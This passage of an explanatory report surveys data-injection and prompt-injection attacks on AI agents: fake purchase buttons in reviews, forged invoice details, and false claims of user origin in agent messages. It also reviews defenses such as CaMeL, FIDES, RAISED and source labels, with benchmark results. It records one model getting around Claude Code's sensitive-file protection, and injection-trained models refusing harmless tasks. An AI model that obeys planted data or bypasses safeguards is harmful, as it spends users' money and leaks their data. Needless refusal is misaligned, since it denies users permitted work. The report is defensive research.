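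FPT IS describes a different procedure for Claude in Chrome, in which the user approves a plan at the start and the agent then acts on its own. The model writes the plan before it reads the page, so the plan lists only harmless steps. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings of the product, but in both, the user has no chance to approve or refuse the purchase itself.

Many users of Claude Code may no longer see the prompts the paper describes. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, the agent takes many actions without asking.

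### Six models without an agent

To measure how often models misread such data, Choi and colleagues first tested them without tools. They wrote 157 test cases in seven categories, including emails, calendar events and GitHub comments. Most of the JSON data came from real services, with personal details removed, while the web pages were synthetic. Each question asked for one detail, such as who wrote the first comment, or for something about the data as a whole, such as how many events it listed. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

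| Model | Success on JSON | Success on web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, 97.8% to 100% of the models' answers about the web pages were correct. For JSON, only 81.2% to 84.8% were correct, so the models were already somewhat unreliable at reading structured data.

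The web figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the web cases were attacks and that the figures are less precise than they look. If so, Sonnet 4.5 was misled by nine attacks and Opus 4.5 by five. GPT-5.2 was misled by all of them, and the gap between it and the other two is large enough to take seriously. The JSON figures are too close together to rank the models, and the safest reading is that all six were misled in roughly a third or more of the cases.

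### AgentDojo

The second experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for testing prompt injection against agents. It asks an agent to carry out ordinary tasks using simulated services, such as a mailbox, a bank account, a Slack workspace and a travel site. Some of the data the tools return contains an attack. Because the services are simulated, the benchmark can check what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money, as well as what it answered. It also measures how many tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, since an agent could resist every attack by refusing every task.

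Choi and colleagues used 96 of these tasks and added 108 attacks that put false information in data the agent trusts. About half of these attacks were in the office suite, which covers mail, calendar and files. For comparison, they ran the benchmark's own 935 instruction injection attacks. Every agent used GPT-5.2, first with no added defense and then with each of several defenses.

Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of attempts against the undefended agent and in at most 0.7% against any defended one. The false data succeeded in 49.1% of attempts (53 of 108) against the undefended agent and in up to 50% (54 of 108) with a defense in place. The defense with the 50% rate therefore made essentially no difference.

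The contrast shows that protection against one attack doesn't carry over to the other. It is weaker evidence that instruction injection is solved, because the 935 attacks came with a public benchmark and developers have had time to train models against attacks like them, whereas the 108 were new. Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, in which attackers kept adjusting their methods, show that resistance to known attacks can overstate resistance to new ones.

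### Nine kinds of defense

The paper assesses nine kinds of defense by reasoning about how each one works, and separately reports how well most of them did in AgentDojo. The table combines the two.

| Defense | Can it prevent the attack, according to the paper? | Attacks that succeeded | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to separate instructions from data | No | 49.1% | Draws no line within the data |
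| Filtering what the model reads | No | 50.0% | Finds no command to detect |
| Checking actions against the user's request | No | 45.4% | The actions fit the request |
| Making a plan before reading outside data | No | 40.7% | False data can still fill in the details of the plan |
| Restricting actions by policy (sandboxing) | Yes, with detailed rules | 22.2% | Detailed rules are costly to write and maintain |
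| Giving untrusted data to a separate model without tools | No | 25.0% | That model passes on false values |
| Data-flow tracking | Yes, with detailed rules | 23.1%, or 0% in strict mode | The strict mode completed few ordinary tasks |
| Random identifiers | Yes, for labeled fields | 28.7% | Can't protect unstructured text |
| Removing punctuation from untrusted text | Yes | Not tested in agents | Damages legitimate content |

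The yes-or-no verdicts describe what a defense could do in principle, and they don't closely match the measurements. The separate model gets a "no" although it let through fewer attacks than random identifiers, which get a "yes". The success rates are a better guide for choosing a defense today, though each comes from one implementation and one underlying model.

GPT-5.2 already has the first kind of defense built in, which is why the undefended agent's result appears in that row. Choi and colleagues suggest that similar training could teach models to separate trusted from untrusted data as well. (Some developers already train models to rank sources by authority.)

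The filter, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, detected none of the 108 false-data attacks. It caught only 34.9% even of the instruction injections, which it was built to detect, so most of the resistance to injections came from the model's own training.

The check on the agent's actions appeared to do slightly better. It used a second AI model to compare what the agent was doing with what the user had asked for. This model allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred 14 to a person, but it correctly identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14. The other 13 referrals cited unrelated concerns, and a reviewer who finds that the stated concern is baseless is likely to let the action through.

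Policies did better because they limit what an agent may do, regardless of the information it receives. If a rule says that payments may go only to known accounts, a false record naming another account cannot redirect a payment there. Progent, the system tested, cut the attack success rate by more than half and still completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The remaining attacks succeeded where no rule covered the detail the attacker had changed.

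The only defense that stopped every attack was the strict mode of CaMeL, a data-flow tracking system, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it.

Removing punctuation is the obvious defense against false boundaries. In the tests on models alone, it cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3% or less, but it was less consistent on web pages, where up to 26.7% of attacks still worked. Many different marks can mislead a model, so the software has to remove a wide range of characters, including ones that links and file paths need. Correct answers fell by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points on JSON and 17 to 31 on web pages.

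### Why random identifiers protected ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, resisted the purchase attack. The three vulnerable web agents numbered the items on a page in order, so an attacker who looked at the page could work out which number the purchase button would get. Atlas gave each item a random identifier when the agent read the page. An attacker has to write his review before then, so he can't know which identifier the button will get.

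The model doesn't need to recognize an attack. It may still mistake the review for a button and try to click it, but the identifier it gives won't match the purchase button's, so the click won't buy anything.

Choi and colleagues applied the same idea to the six models, using random six-character tags. Attacks on web page data that used the wrong tag, or none, never succeeded. Attacks given the correct tag worked 60% to 100% of the time. Four of the models had not been fooled every time with ordinary numbering, and all four were fooled more often with the correct tag. For Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. Random tags may have made entries more convincing to the models than simple numbers did. The protection depends entirely on the attacker not knowing the tag. If the tags consist of lowercase letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities, so guessing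 one is impractical unless the software leaks or reuses tags.

On JSON, the researchers attached the tag to the name of every field and told the model to trust only fields with the right tag. This cut the success rate to 3% or less, even after a correct guess. They don't explain why a correct guess mattered so much more on web pages than on JSON.

In AgentDojo, the tags cut the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account history when the user had asked for the total. The false item had the wrong tag, but the agent counted it anyway. Ordinary software could discard wrongly tagged items before doing the sum, which would be safer than relying on the model to notice the tag.

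Random identifiers are easy to add, and web agents have little reason to keep numbering buttons in order. But they protect only against a false reference to something real. They would not have helped with the name of Maria's reading group, which was misleading but appeared in its proper field. They also did not make Atlas safe in general. In *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zahn (2026) reported on an email that hijacked five AI browsers, apparently including Atlas. By then OpenAI was about to shut Atlas down, on August 9, 2026. Zahn doesn't connect the shutdown to either attack.

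### Vendors' responses and a retest

The researchers reported their findings to the companies in January 2026, according to FPT IS. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper came out. In July, Woohyuk Choi, the paper's first author, told The Hacker News that nobody had told the team about any released or planned fix. The companies could have changed their products without telling the team.

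The team therefore repeated the purchase attack that month on Claude in Chrome with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and it still worked. *Agent Data Injection*, a short post by Choi for his laboratory, also reports this for Opus 4.8. The retest shows that these two models didn't solve the problem. FPT IS concludes more broadly that a stronger model won't solve it, which the retest doesn't establish. The team gives no success rates for the retest, and the first experiment found large differences between models on web pages, so the attack may well succeed less often on the newer models than it did on Sonnet 4.5.

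Opus 4.8 recognized the attack only after it had placed the order. It identified the disguised purchase button and the planted review, and refused to click "OK" on the confirmation, though that button only closed the receipt. The model could evidently tell a false entry from a real one once it saw the result. A shop that asks for a second confirmation before charging the card would have given it a chance to do so in time, but one-click purchasing is designed to remove that step.

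## Telling a model which sources have authority

Developers can tell a model which sources it should take instructions from and which it should treat only as information. They write rules, train models to follow them, and use software to label incoming text. All of these measures depend on the model complying, unlike software that blocks an action regardless of the model's decision.

### OpenAI's ranking of sources

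OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The part that ranks sources, called the chain of command, is "fundamentally unchanged", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the new text with the old. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, gives the ranking in full:

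1. Root rules, which only the Spec itself can set
2. System messages, which come from OpenAI
3. Instructions from developers
4. Instructions from users
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that context can override
6. Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text, all of which have no authority

OpenAI bases these levels on each message's role, such as "user" or "tool", which the application sets. A stranger can claim in an email to be the developer, but the email still arrives in a tool message. A model that followed this rule would have ignored the emails in which Wu and colleagues posed as an agent's developer and user. The model's own messages rank as low as tool messages, so a stranger's request gains no authority if the agent repeats it in a summary.

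The protection depends on developers using the roles correctly. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data, so an application might put a fetched email there. Unless the application marks the email as untrusted, text written by a stranger then has the user's authority.

A user can also give authority to a source that has none. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an intruder has changed them to include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator rights. The model should notice that an IT department is unlikely to ask for this, and check with the user before acting. Because the user has delegated authority to the page, the model can detect the tampering only from the content, and it might miss a subtler change.

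The ranking also covers only instructions. In the library's notice to Maria, the library's sentences and the stranger's group name arrive in the same tool message, and the agent shouldn't follow instructions in either. The ranking doesn't help the agent decide which to believe about Friday's opening hours.

The October 2026 version partly covers facts. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section on context, which applies to earlier conversations, saved memories, files and tool results. A model should weigh the usefulness of such material against the risk that it is outdated or misread. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is a good rule for genuine artifacts, because the agent only has to notice that the account number differs from the one it paid last time and doesn't need to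 work out who wrote it.

Mowshowitz notes that manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category. He also regrets that the rule about limiting side effects has dropped from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly switch it off. The Spec describes intended behavior, and Cornelißen points out that OpenAI concedes its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

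Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, relies more on judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision increased the difference.

Under the version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on it, and from users. It treats documents, search results and tool outputs, including any instructions in them, as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but shouldn't follow them just because they are in the email.

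Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Claude should also be wary of text in a user's message that is presented as coming from the business that runs the product, unless it is only a request to be more careful. Claude would honor that request from an ordinary user anyway, so it matters little who wrote it.

Anthropic asks Claude to match its trust in each channel to how secure that channel is, and never to assume that a channel is fully secure. A channel's security depends on who can write to it and whether Claude can inspect it. If an AI agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved.

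Claude should ask who can put text in the library's notice and in Sentry's error reports, but it usually can't tell from reading them. The developer of the mail tool would have to explain, for instance in the tool's description, that any member can choose a group's name.

### Instruction hierarchy and spotlighting (2024)

A written rule has little effect until training makes a model follow it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples of conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions. It learned to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting lower-ranking instruction, but still followed lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with higher-ranking ones. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published the same year, ranked tools lowest. Mowshowitz writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that, by default, the model had to treat any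 instructions in tool outputs, files and quoted text as information rather than commands.

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2024, changes the text a model receives instead of the model itself. Software marks the start and end of outside text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes it, and the system prompt states that text in this form is only data. Hines and colleagues reported that the attack success rate fell from more than 50% to below 2% on the GPT models they tested.

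Spotlighting hasn't worked well on at least some newer models. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark. With Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, attacks succeeded 39.5% of the time without spotlighting and 43.9% with it. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The models, tasks and attacks all differ from those in the 2024 tests, so this doesn't refute the original result, but a developer can't assume the method will work on a new model without testing it.

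Later work has mostly focused on training. SecAlign (2025) uses inputs that contain an injected instruction and trains a model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection. Its successor, SecAlign++, takes the preferred responses from the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) described a model trained through self-play to find attacks, so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses before it releases a model widely. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

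### When the user needs a tool's instructions followed

Tool outputs often contain instructions that the agent has to follow. A website may require the agent to confirm a change by entering a code the site has just sent, or an error message may include steps for retrying a failed booking. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained to resist injection sometimes stop when they reach such instructions.

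In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to change a password without asking for further help. The agent needs a verification code, which it can get through its tools. The original model fetches the code and changes the password, while the trained model stops and asks the user for the code. The user had already authorized the whole task, though many people would welcome a pause before an agent enters a security code. Dhouib and colleagues blame the training examples, which constantly penalize following instructions in tool outputs and seldom reward it. A model can then learn the shortcut of taking facts from tool outputs and ignoring any guidance in them.

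Their own method, RAISED, uses two copies of the same model: a "teacher" that stays fixed and a "student" that they train.

1. The teacher invents small tasks with working tools, including many in which a tool's reply contains guidance that the agent needs.
2. The teacher solves each task. The researchers record the probabilities it gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at every step.
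3. In a separate run, without seeing the user's request, the teacher writes injections and picks where to put them in the tool replies.
4. The student sees the solved tasks, sometimes clean and sometimes with the injections, and learns to give the same probabilities as the teacher gave on the clean version.

In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes the sum over all steps i of

D(qᵢ ∥ p(· | hᵢ′))

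where qᵢ is the teacher's distribution over the next token in the clean text, p is the student's, and hᵢ′ is the text the student sees, with or without the injection. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The useful guidance is present in both versions of a task, so ignoring tool replies altogether would make the student's score worse. It does best by disregarding only the injection.

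The table shows the results for Gemma. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which the outside content may also contain instructions that the agent must follow. "Completed" is the share of tasks finished when there was no attack.

| Defense | AgentDojo: completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
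| Spotlighting | 80.4% | 43.9% | 61.7% | 54.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (a filter) | 84.5% | 16.1% | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ stopped almost every attack, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. Tool outputs in AgentDyn can contain legitimate instructions, so the larger drop there fits the researchers' explanation. On five other tool-use benchmarks, SecAlign++ did about as well as the original model or better, so its distrust did not make the agent useless in general. Blanket distrust does the most damage in tasks where the next step depends on instructions from a website or another service.

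RAISED lost little usefulness in either benchmark. During attacks on AgentDojo, it completed 80.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 64.0% for the undefended model and 42.9% with the filter. The filter seems to have protected the agent partly by stopping its work.

These attacks were static, meaning nobody adjusted them to get around the defense. RAISED also gives the student no evidence of who wrote a line. The student learns from examples which advice belongs to a task, so the method offers less assurance against advice that suits the task, such as the false fix in the Sentry reports.

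### Scores for current models

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported on October 7, 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. The indirect score matters more for an agent that reads mail. If it is the share of attacks resisted, about one in 35 got through. If the attempts were also independent, an attacker who sent 24 emails, at almost no cost, would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

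OpenAI's scores aren't comparable with AgentDojo results, because they depend on which attacks the testers use and how many tries they allow. Dhouib and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, on AgentDojo, again with static attacks. They measured 5.8% attack success with no added defense and 0.9% with RAISED. The kind of attack matters even more. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's standard injections, but false data misled it about half the time, so a high injection score is weak evidence that a model will resist false data.

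### Labels on messages from other agents

Agents also receive messages from other agents, often through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Each message is mostly a request, so the receiving agent has to decide how much authority the sender has. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) tested whether a label attached to the message helps the agent decide.

Han compared two labels. The weak label indicated only that the message had arrived through A2A. The strong label described it as an untrusted message from another agent and included a warning not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets. The system prompt repeated the warning. In half the runs, the attacker's message included a false claim that it came directly from the user.

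Han tested each of the resulting four combinations 20 times with every pairing of three agent programs (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes) and five Chinese models, for 1,200 runs in total. Claude Code also ran on these models, so none of the results come from Claude.

Each run had one of four outcomes:

- A: the model refused.
- B: it carried out part of the malicious request.
- C: it went along with the request, but the agent's other safeguards stopped it.
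- D: the attack succeeded completely.

The breach rate is the share of runs in which the model failed to refuse, or (B + C + D) / (A + B + C + D). It was 49.2% overall, while 28.3% of the attacks succeeded completely. The breach rate is the better measure of how well a label works, because a label can only influence the model, and a sandbox or file restriction may still stop the damage after the model fails to refuse.

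| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, false claim | Strong label, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| Hermes | Not run | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

Compared with no label, the strong label cut the breach rate by 56 percentage points on OpenClaw and 61 on Claude Code. The size of the reduction is uncertain because Han ran the unlabeled tests separately. In a smaller test that alternated unlabeled and weakly labeled runs on one day, the weak label cut the breach rate by 10 and 17 points, neither statistically significant, compared with 15 and 32 in the main results. Han did no same-day test of the strong label, and therefore draws a conclusion only about the direction of the effect. The comparison between the strong and weak labels doesn't depend on the unlabeled runs.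 When the message made no false claim, the breach rate was 29 to 41 points lower with the strong label than with the weak one.

The false claim of origin removed much of the strong label's benefit. On Claude Code, it raised the breach rate under that label from 13% to 52%, about the same as under the weak label. It also raised the rate on Hermes but made no clear difference on OpenClaw. Han can't say which feature explains the varying results, since the programs differ in their prompts, safeguards and how they store memories.

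The choice of model mattered at least as much. With the strong label and no false claim, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max refused every time, while Kimi K2.7 Code failed to refuse in 61.7% of runs and MiniMax-M3 in 53.3%. With the false claim, Kimi K2.7 Code failed to refuse in 95% of runs.

### The effect of one remembered task

In another 320 runs, all with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, Han gave the agent a memory of an earlier task of the same type. The breach rate averaged 40% without a memory. It fell to 6.2% when the agent remembered that the earlier task had failed, and rose to 81.2% when it remembered a success. With one memory of each kind, it was 41.2% or 43.8%, depending on which came first.

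A remembered success could largely cancel the effect of the strong label. On Claude Code, with no false claim, it raised the breach rate from 10% to 80%. Han suggests that models give their own memory more weight than a label on a message, but the experiment didn't measure this directly. Each of these figures comes from only 20 runs, and Han chose the combinations because of their earlier results, so some of the change may be chance. But a drop from 81.2% to 6.2% is far too large for chance alone. The remembered success had no warning, whereas in Han's previous study, the model refused every time once the memory itself was labeled "untrusted".

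### What the strong label cost

Han also gave agents 480 harmless tasks, with and without the strong label. OpenClaw completed all of its tasks. On Claude Code, the label interfered with a request to add a read-only calculator to the agent's tools. GLM-5.3 always added it without the label but refused all 20 times with the label. DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 95% to 15%, mostly because Claude Code's protection for sensitive files stopped it. MiniMax-M3 still completed every request, but in several runs it got around that protection to do so.

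GLM-5.3 was one of the two models that had refused every attack under the strong label when the message made no false claim. Its refusals here show the same problem as the unfinished password change. Under the label, the model was supposed to not follow instructions embedded in the message, but also to reply as it would to a colleague's request. The whole message was a request, so it was unclear which of the two instructions applied.

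### Labels without authentication

Han points out that a statement about where a message came from is part of its content and doesn't prove anything. The experiment shows that this is a problem even when the label is accurate. The agent's own software attached the strong label, which correctly described the message as coming from another agent. The attacker falsely claimed to be the user. The model received both as text and had to choose between them, and on two of the three programs it chose wrongly more often when the false claim was added.

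The software had better evidence of who sent the message, because the attacker had connected with a valid credential and A2A carries the sender's identity in the connection's login data, outside the message. On OpenClaw and Claude Code, that identity never reached the code that builds the model's input, so Han had to use a fixed placeholder instead of the sender's name (on OpenClaw, the word "user"). An agent loses similar evidence when a mail tool drops the server's DKIM result and passes on only a display name.

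A text label is still worth including because it is easy to add and made the models refuse more often when the attacker didn't dispute it. It can also give a model facts it couldn't work out alone, such as that anyone can submit an error report. But a model can't tell from the label itself whether it is accurate, and the label has no more authority than a competing claim in the same text. A model may also give more weight to information in its memory than to the label.

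To turn the label into evidence, the software has to verify the sender, tie the result to the exact text it covers, and pass it on in a form that an outsider can't imitate. Random tags like those Choi and colleagues tested are one way to prevent imitation. Han's figures don't apply to such a system, because a false claim of origin would fail the check before the model read it.

Authentication would have identified the sender in Han's test. It would not have exposed the problem in the library's notice, because the library really did send it and a stranger had supplied only four of the words. Even when a source label is verified, the model can still fail to follow it. Relying on labels is reasonable when an agent is sorting or summarizing mail, but before it sends credentials or pays a bill, software outside the model should check where the request and its details came from.

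## Tracking data from its source to the agent's action

Software outside the model can check where a payment's details came from only if the source label is still attached when the agent acts. Agents rarely pass on a whole email. They may extract an account number or condense three messages into a sentence, and the result doesn't carry the original labels unless software copies them. Data-flow tracking labels each value when a tool returns it, copies the label to anything made from that value, and blocks an action if the labels break a fixed rule, regardless of how the model interprets the data.

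### CaMeL

CaMeL comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". It extends his own 2023 idea of dividing an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

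1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It sees no emails or documents.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an email, a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the text and returns the fact in a set format. The interpreter stores it in a variable.
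4. The interpreter keeps a record for each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function written in advance) examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

The interpreter can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, according to TechSpot.

An instruction hidden in an email can mislead the quarantined model. It can't add a step to a plan that already exists, but it can change a value the plan uses. If the plan is to find Bob's address and write to him, the variable meant for his address may end up holding the attacker's. The source records are meant to catch this. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, an address extracted from an untrusted email is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the policy check.

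### FIDES

A plan written in advance doesn't suit a request such as "do today's tasks on my to-do list", because the agent has to read the list before it knows what to do. Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time instead. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe these steps:

1. Every value has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, such as a list of permitted readers. The user's request is trusted.
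2. When a tool replies, the software shows the planning model the trusted fields and replaces each untrusted field with the name of a variable.
3. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. The result goes into a new variable that inherits the label.
4. The planner can also open a variable and read it, but its whole context then counts as untrusted.
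5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the rule for that tool.

Labels combine cautiously. Anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read both of two documents may read a summary of them. Costa and colleagues write the combination as ⊔. Their general rule for an action with consequences is

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted

where ℓ_f is the integrity label of the decision to call the tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are those of its arguments. One untrusted argument is enough to stop the call. A policy can make an exception for a yes-or-no answer, which gives an attacker very little room to influence the planner.

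### A signed invoice

In an invented example, a café owner buys flour from a mill that bills her through an online invoicing service. She asks her agent to pay the mill's latest invoice. A stranger has opened an account with the service under the mill's name and sent her an invoice with his own bank details. The service notified her of this invoice in an email with a valid signature.

Suppose her mail tool returns the notice in separate fields and labels each one according to who set it.

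| Value | Who set it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Request to pay the latest invoice | Café owner | Trusted |
| Sender's address | Invoicing service, confirmed by DMARC | Trusted |
| Invoice number and date | Invoicing service | Trusted |
| Business name | Stranger | Untrusted |
| Bank account number | Stranger | Untrusted |
| Amount | Stranger | Untrusted |
| Decision to make a payment | Planner, from the owner's request | Trusted |

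The agent finds the notice, has the quarantined model extract the account number and amount, and proposes the payment. The email contains no instructions to the agent, and the quarantined model reads the details correctly. The payment tool receives a trusted decision to pay, but its two arguments are untrusted because they came from the email.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample policy that forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount is untrusted. With that policy, the interpreter stops the payment just before the money leaves. The general rule in FIDES would stop it at the same point.

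However, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a looser rule for payments, which checks the decision to pay but not the arguments. Under that rule, the money would go to the stranger. The rule works against injected commands, which the test contained, but not against a false account number. What an agent blocks therefore depends on its rules as well as on whether it tracks its data.

The strict rule would also stop the mill's real invoice, because the mill typed in its account number too. A better plan would take the account number from the owner's saved payees, which she entered herself, and ask her to confirm only the amount.

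Even with trusted arguments, a stranger could still influence the payment. Suppose the owner's standing instruction is to pay the mill its usual amount whenever an invoice arrives. The payee and the amount would both be trusted, but the stranger's notice would trigger the payment. The mill would be paid twice, which is easier to correct than paying a stranger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis, finds that labels that follow data but not a plan's branches are insufficient for some plans.

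### Security and usefulness in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, using 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21, and adding the policy checks reduced it to none. (The benchmark still counted three, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had really worked.)

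The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged across the benchmark's four suites.

| Model | No defense | Labels and policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Hiding untrusted text made the policy interfere less with the agent's tasks, because the planner's context stayed trusted for longer. The stronger model also used the variables better. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

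The security result leaves out attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as planted praise for a tourist sight. FIDES isn't designed to stop those.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance, reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks. Later tests by other groups found much lower figures. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) reports 31.0% on a mix of AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, with 99.3% of attacks blocked. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.9% on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 87.2% for the same model with no defense. AgentDyn's open-ended tasks are especially hard to complete with a plan fixed in advance, which probably explains part of the drop to 31.0% but not the drop to 37.9%. The tests also used different models and settings, so a developer would have to measure how much CaMeL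 reduces a particular agent's task completion.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to data-flow tracking. In practice, an agent without tracking often has to ask a person before every action with consequences, yet benchmarks count those tasks as completed. They counted only the tasks that an agent finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for each such action finished 24.3%, while FIDES, which tracks data flow, finished 50.1%.

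### Planning around the rules

The same Microsoft-led group built PRUDENTIA, an improved version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the labels and rules so that the planner doesn't open a variable unnecessarily and lose permission to act. PRUDENTIA finished 59.1% of the tasks without approval. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the benchmark (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

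PRUDENTIA also lets the user endorse untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is convenient but risky with genuine messages. If the café owner endorses the whole invoice email because it really came from the invoicing service, she also endorses the stranger's account number. Asking her only about that number, and showing her who supplied it, would be safer. Kolluri and colleagues expect that labels could help with such prompts, but they leave the design to future work.

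CaMeLoT checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the agent could take under the plan and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it reports the problem to the planner, which writes a new plan. In the invoice example, CaMeLoT could detect from the plan that the account number would come from an email, and reject the plan before the agent opened the mailbox. The planner might then take the number from the saved payees instead. Rules that depend on actual values still can't be checked until the plan runs.

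Two other projects extend CaMeL to new settings. When one agent delegates work to another, it may write a value from a tool into the instructions it sends, which separates the value from its label. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) keeps the labels by passing such values as variables. Its tests used only a trivial policy, so they don't show how well stricter rules work across agents. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole plan, including alternatives for what it might find, before another model looks at the screen.

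*ConfGuard* compares a proposed value with a model of the machine the agent is maintaining and rejects values that are physically inconsistent with the model. This can catch a false reading from a trusted source, which source labels can't do. An equivalent check for an invoice would compare the amount and account number with earlier bills.

### Agent-Sentry

Agent-Sentry, published in March 2026 and unrelated to the Sentry error tracker, learns from an agent's earlier runs instead of relying on rules that developers write. For each proposed action, it looks at where every argument came from and applies up to three checks:

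1. A classifier compares the pattern of sources and tool calls with earlier legitimate and malicious runs. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
2. For ambiguous actions, a list of values from earlier legitimate runs can clear familiar recipients, accounts and files, provided that they come from a trusted source this time.
3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request.

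Sequeira and Iqbal built a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, on which Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. Sequeira and Iqbal also compared Agent-Sentry with other defenses on recorded runs of AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks.

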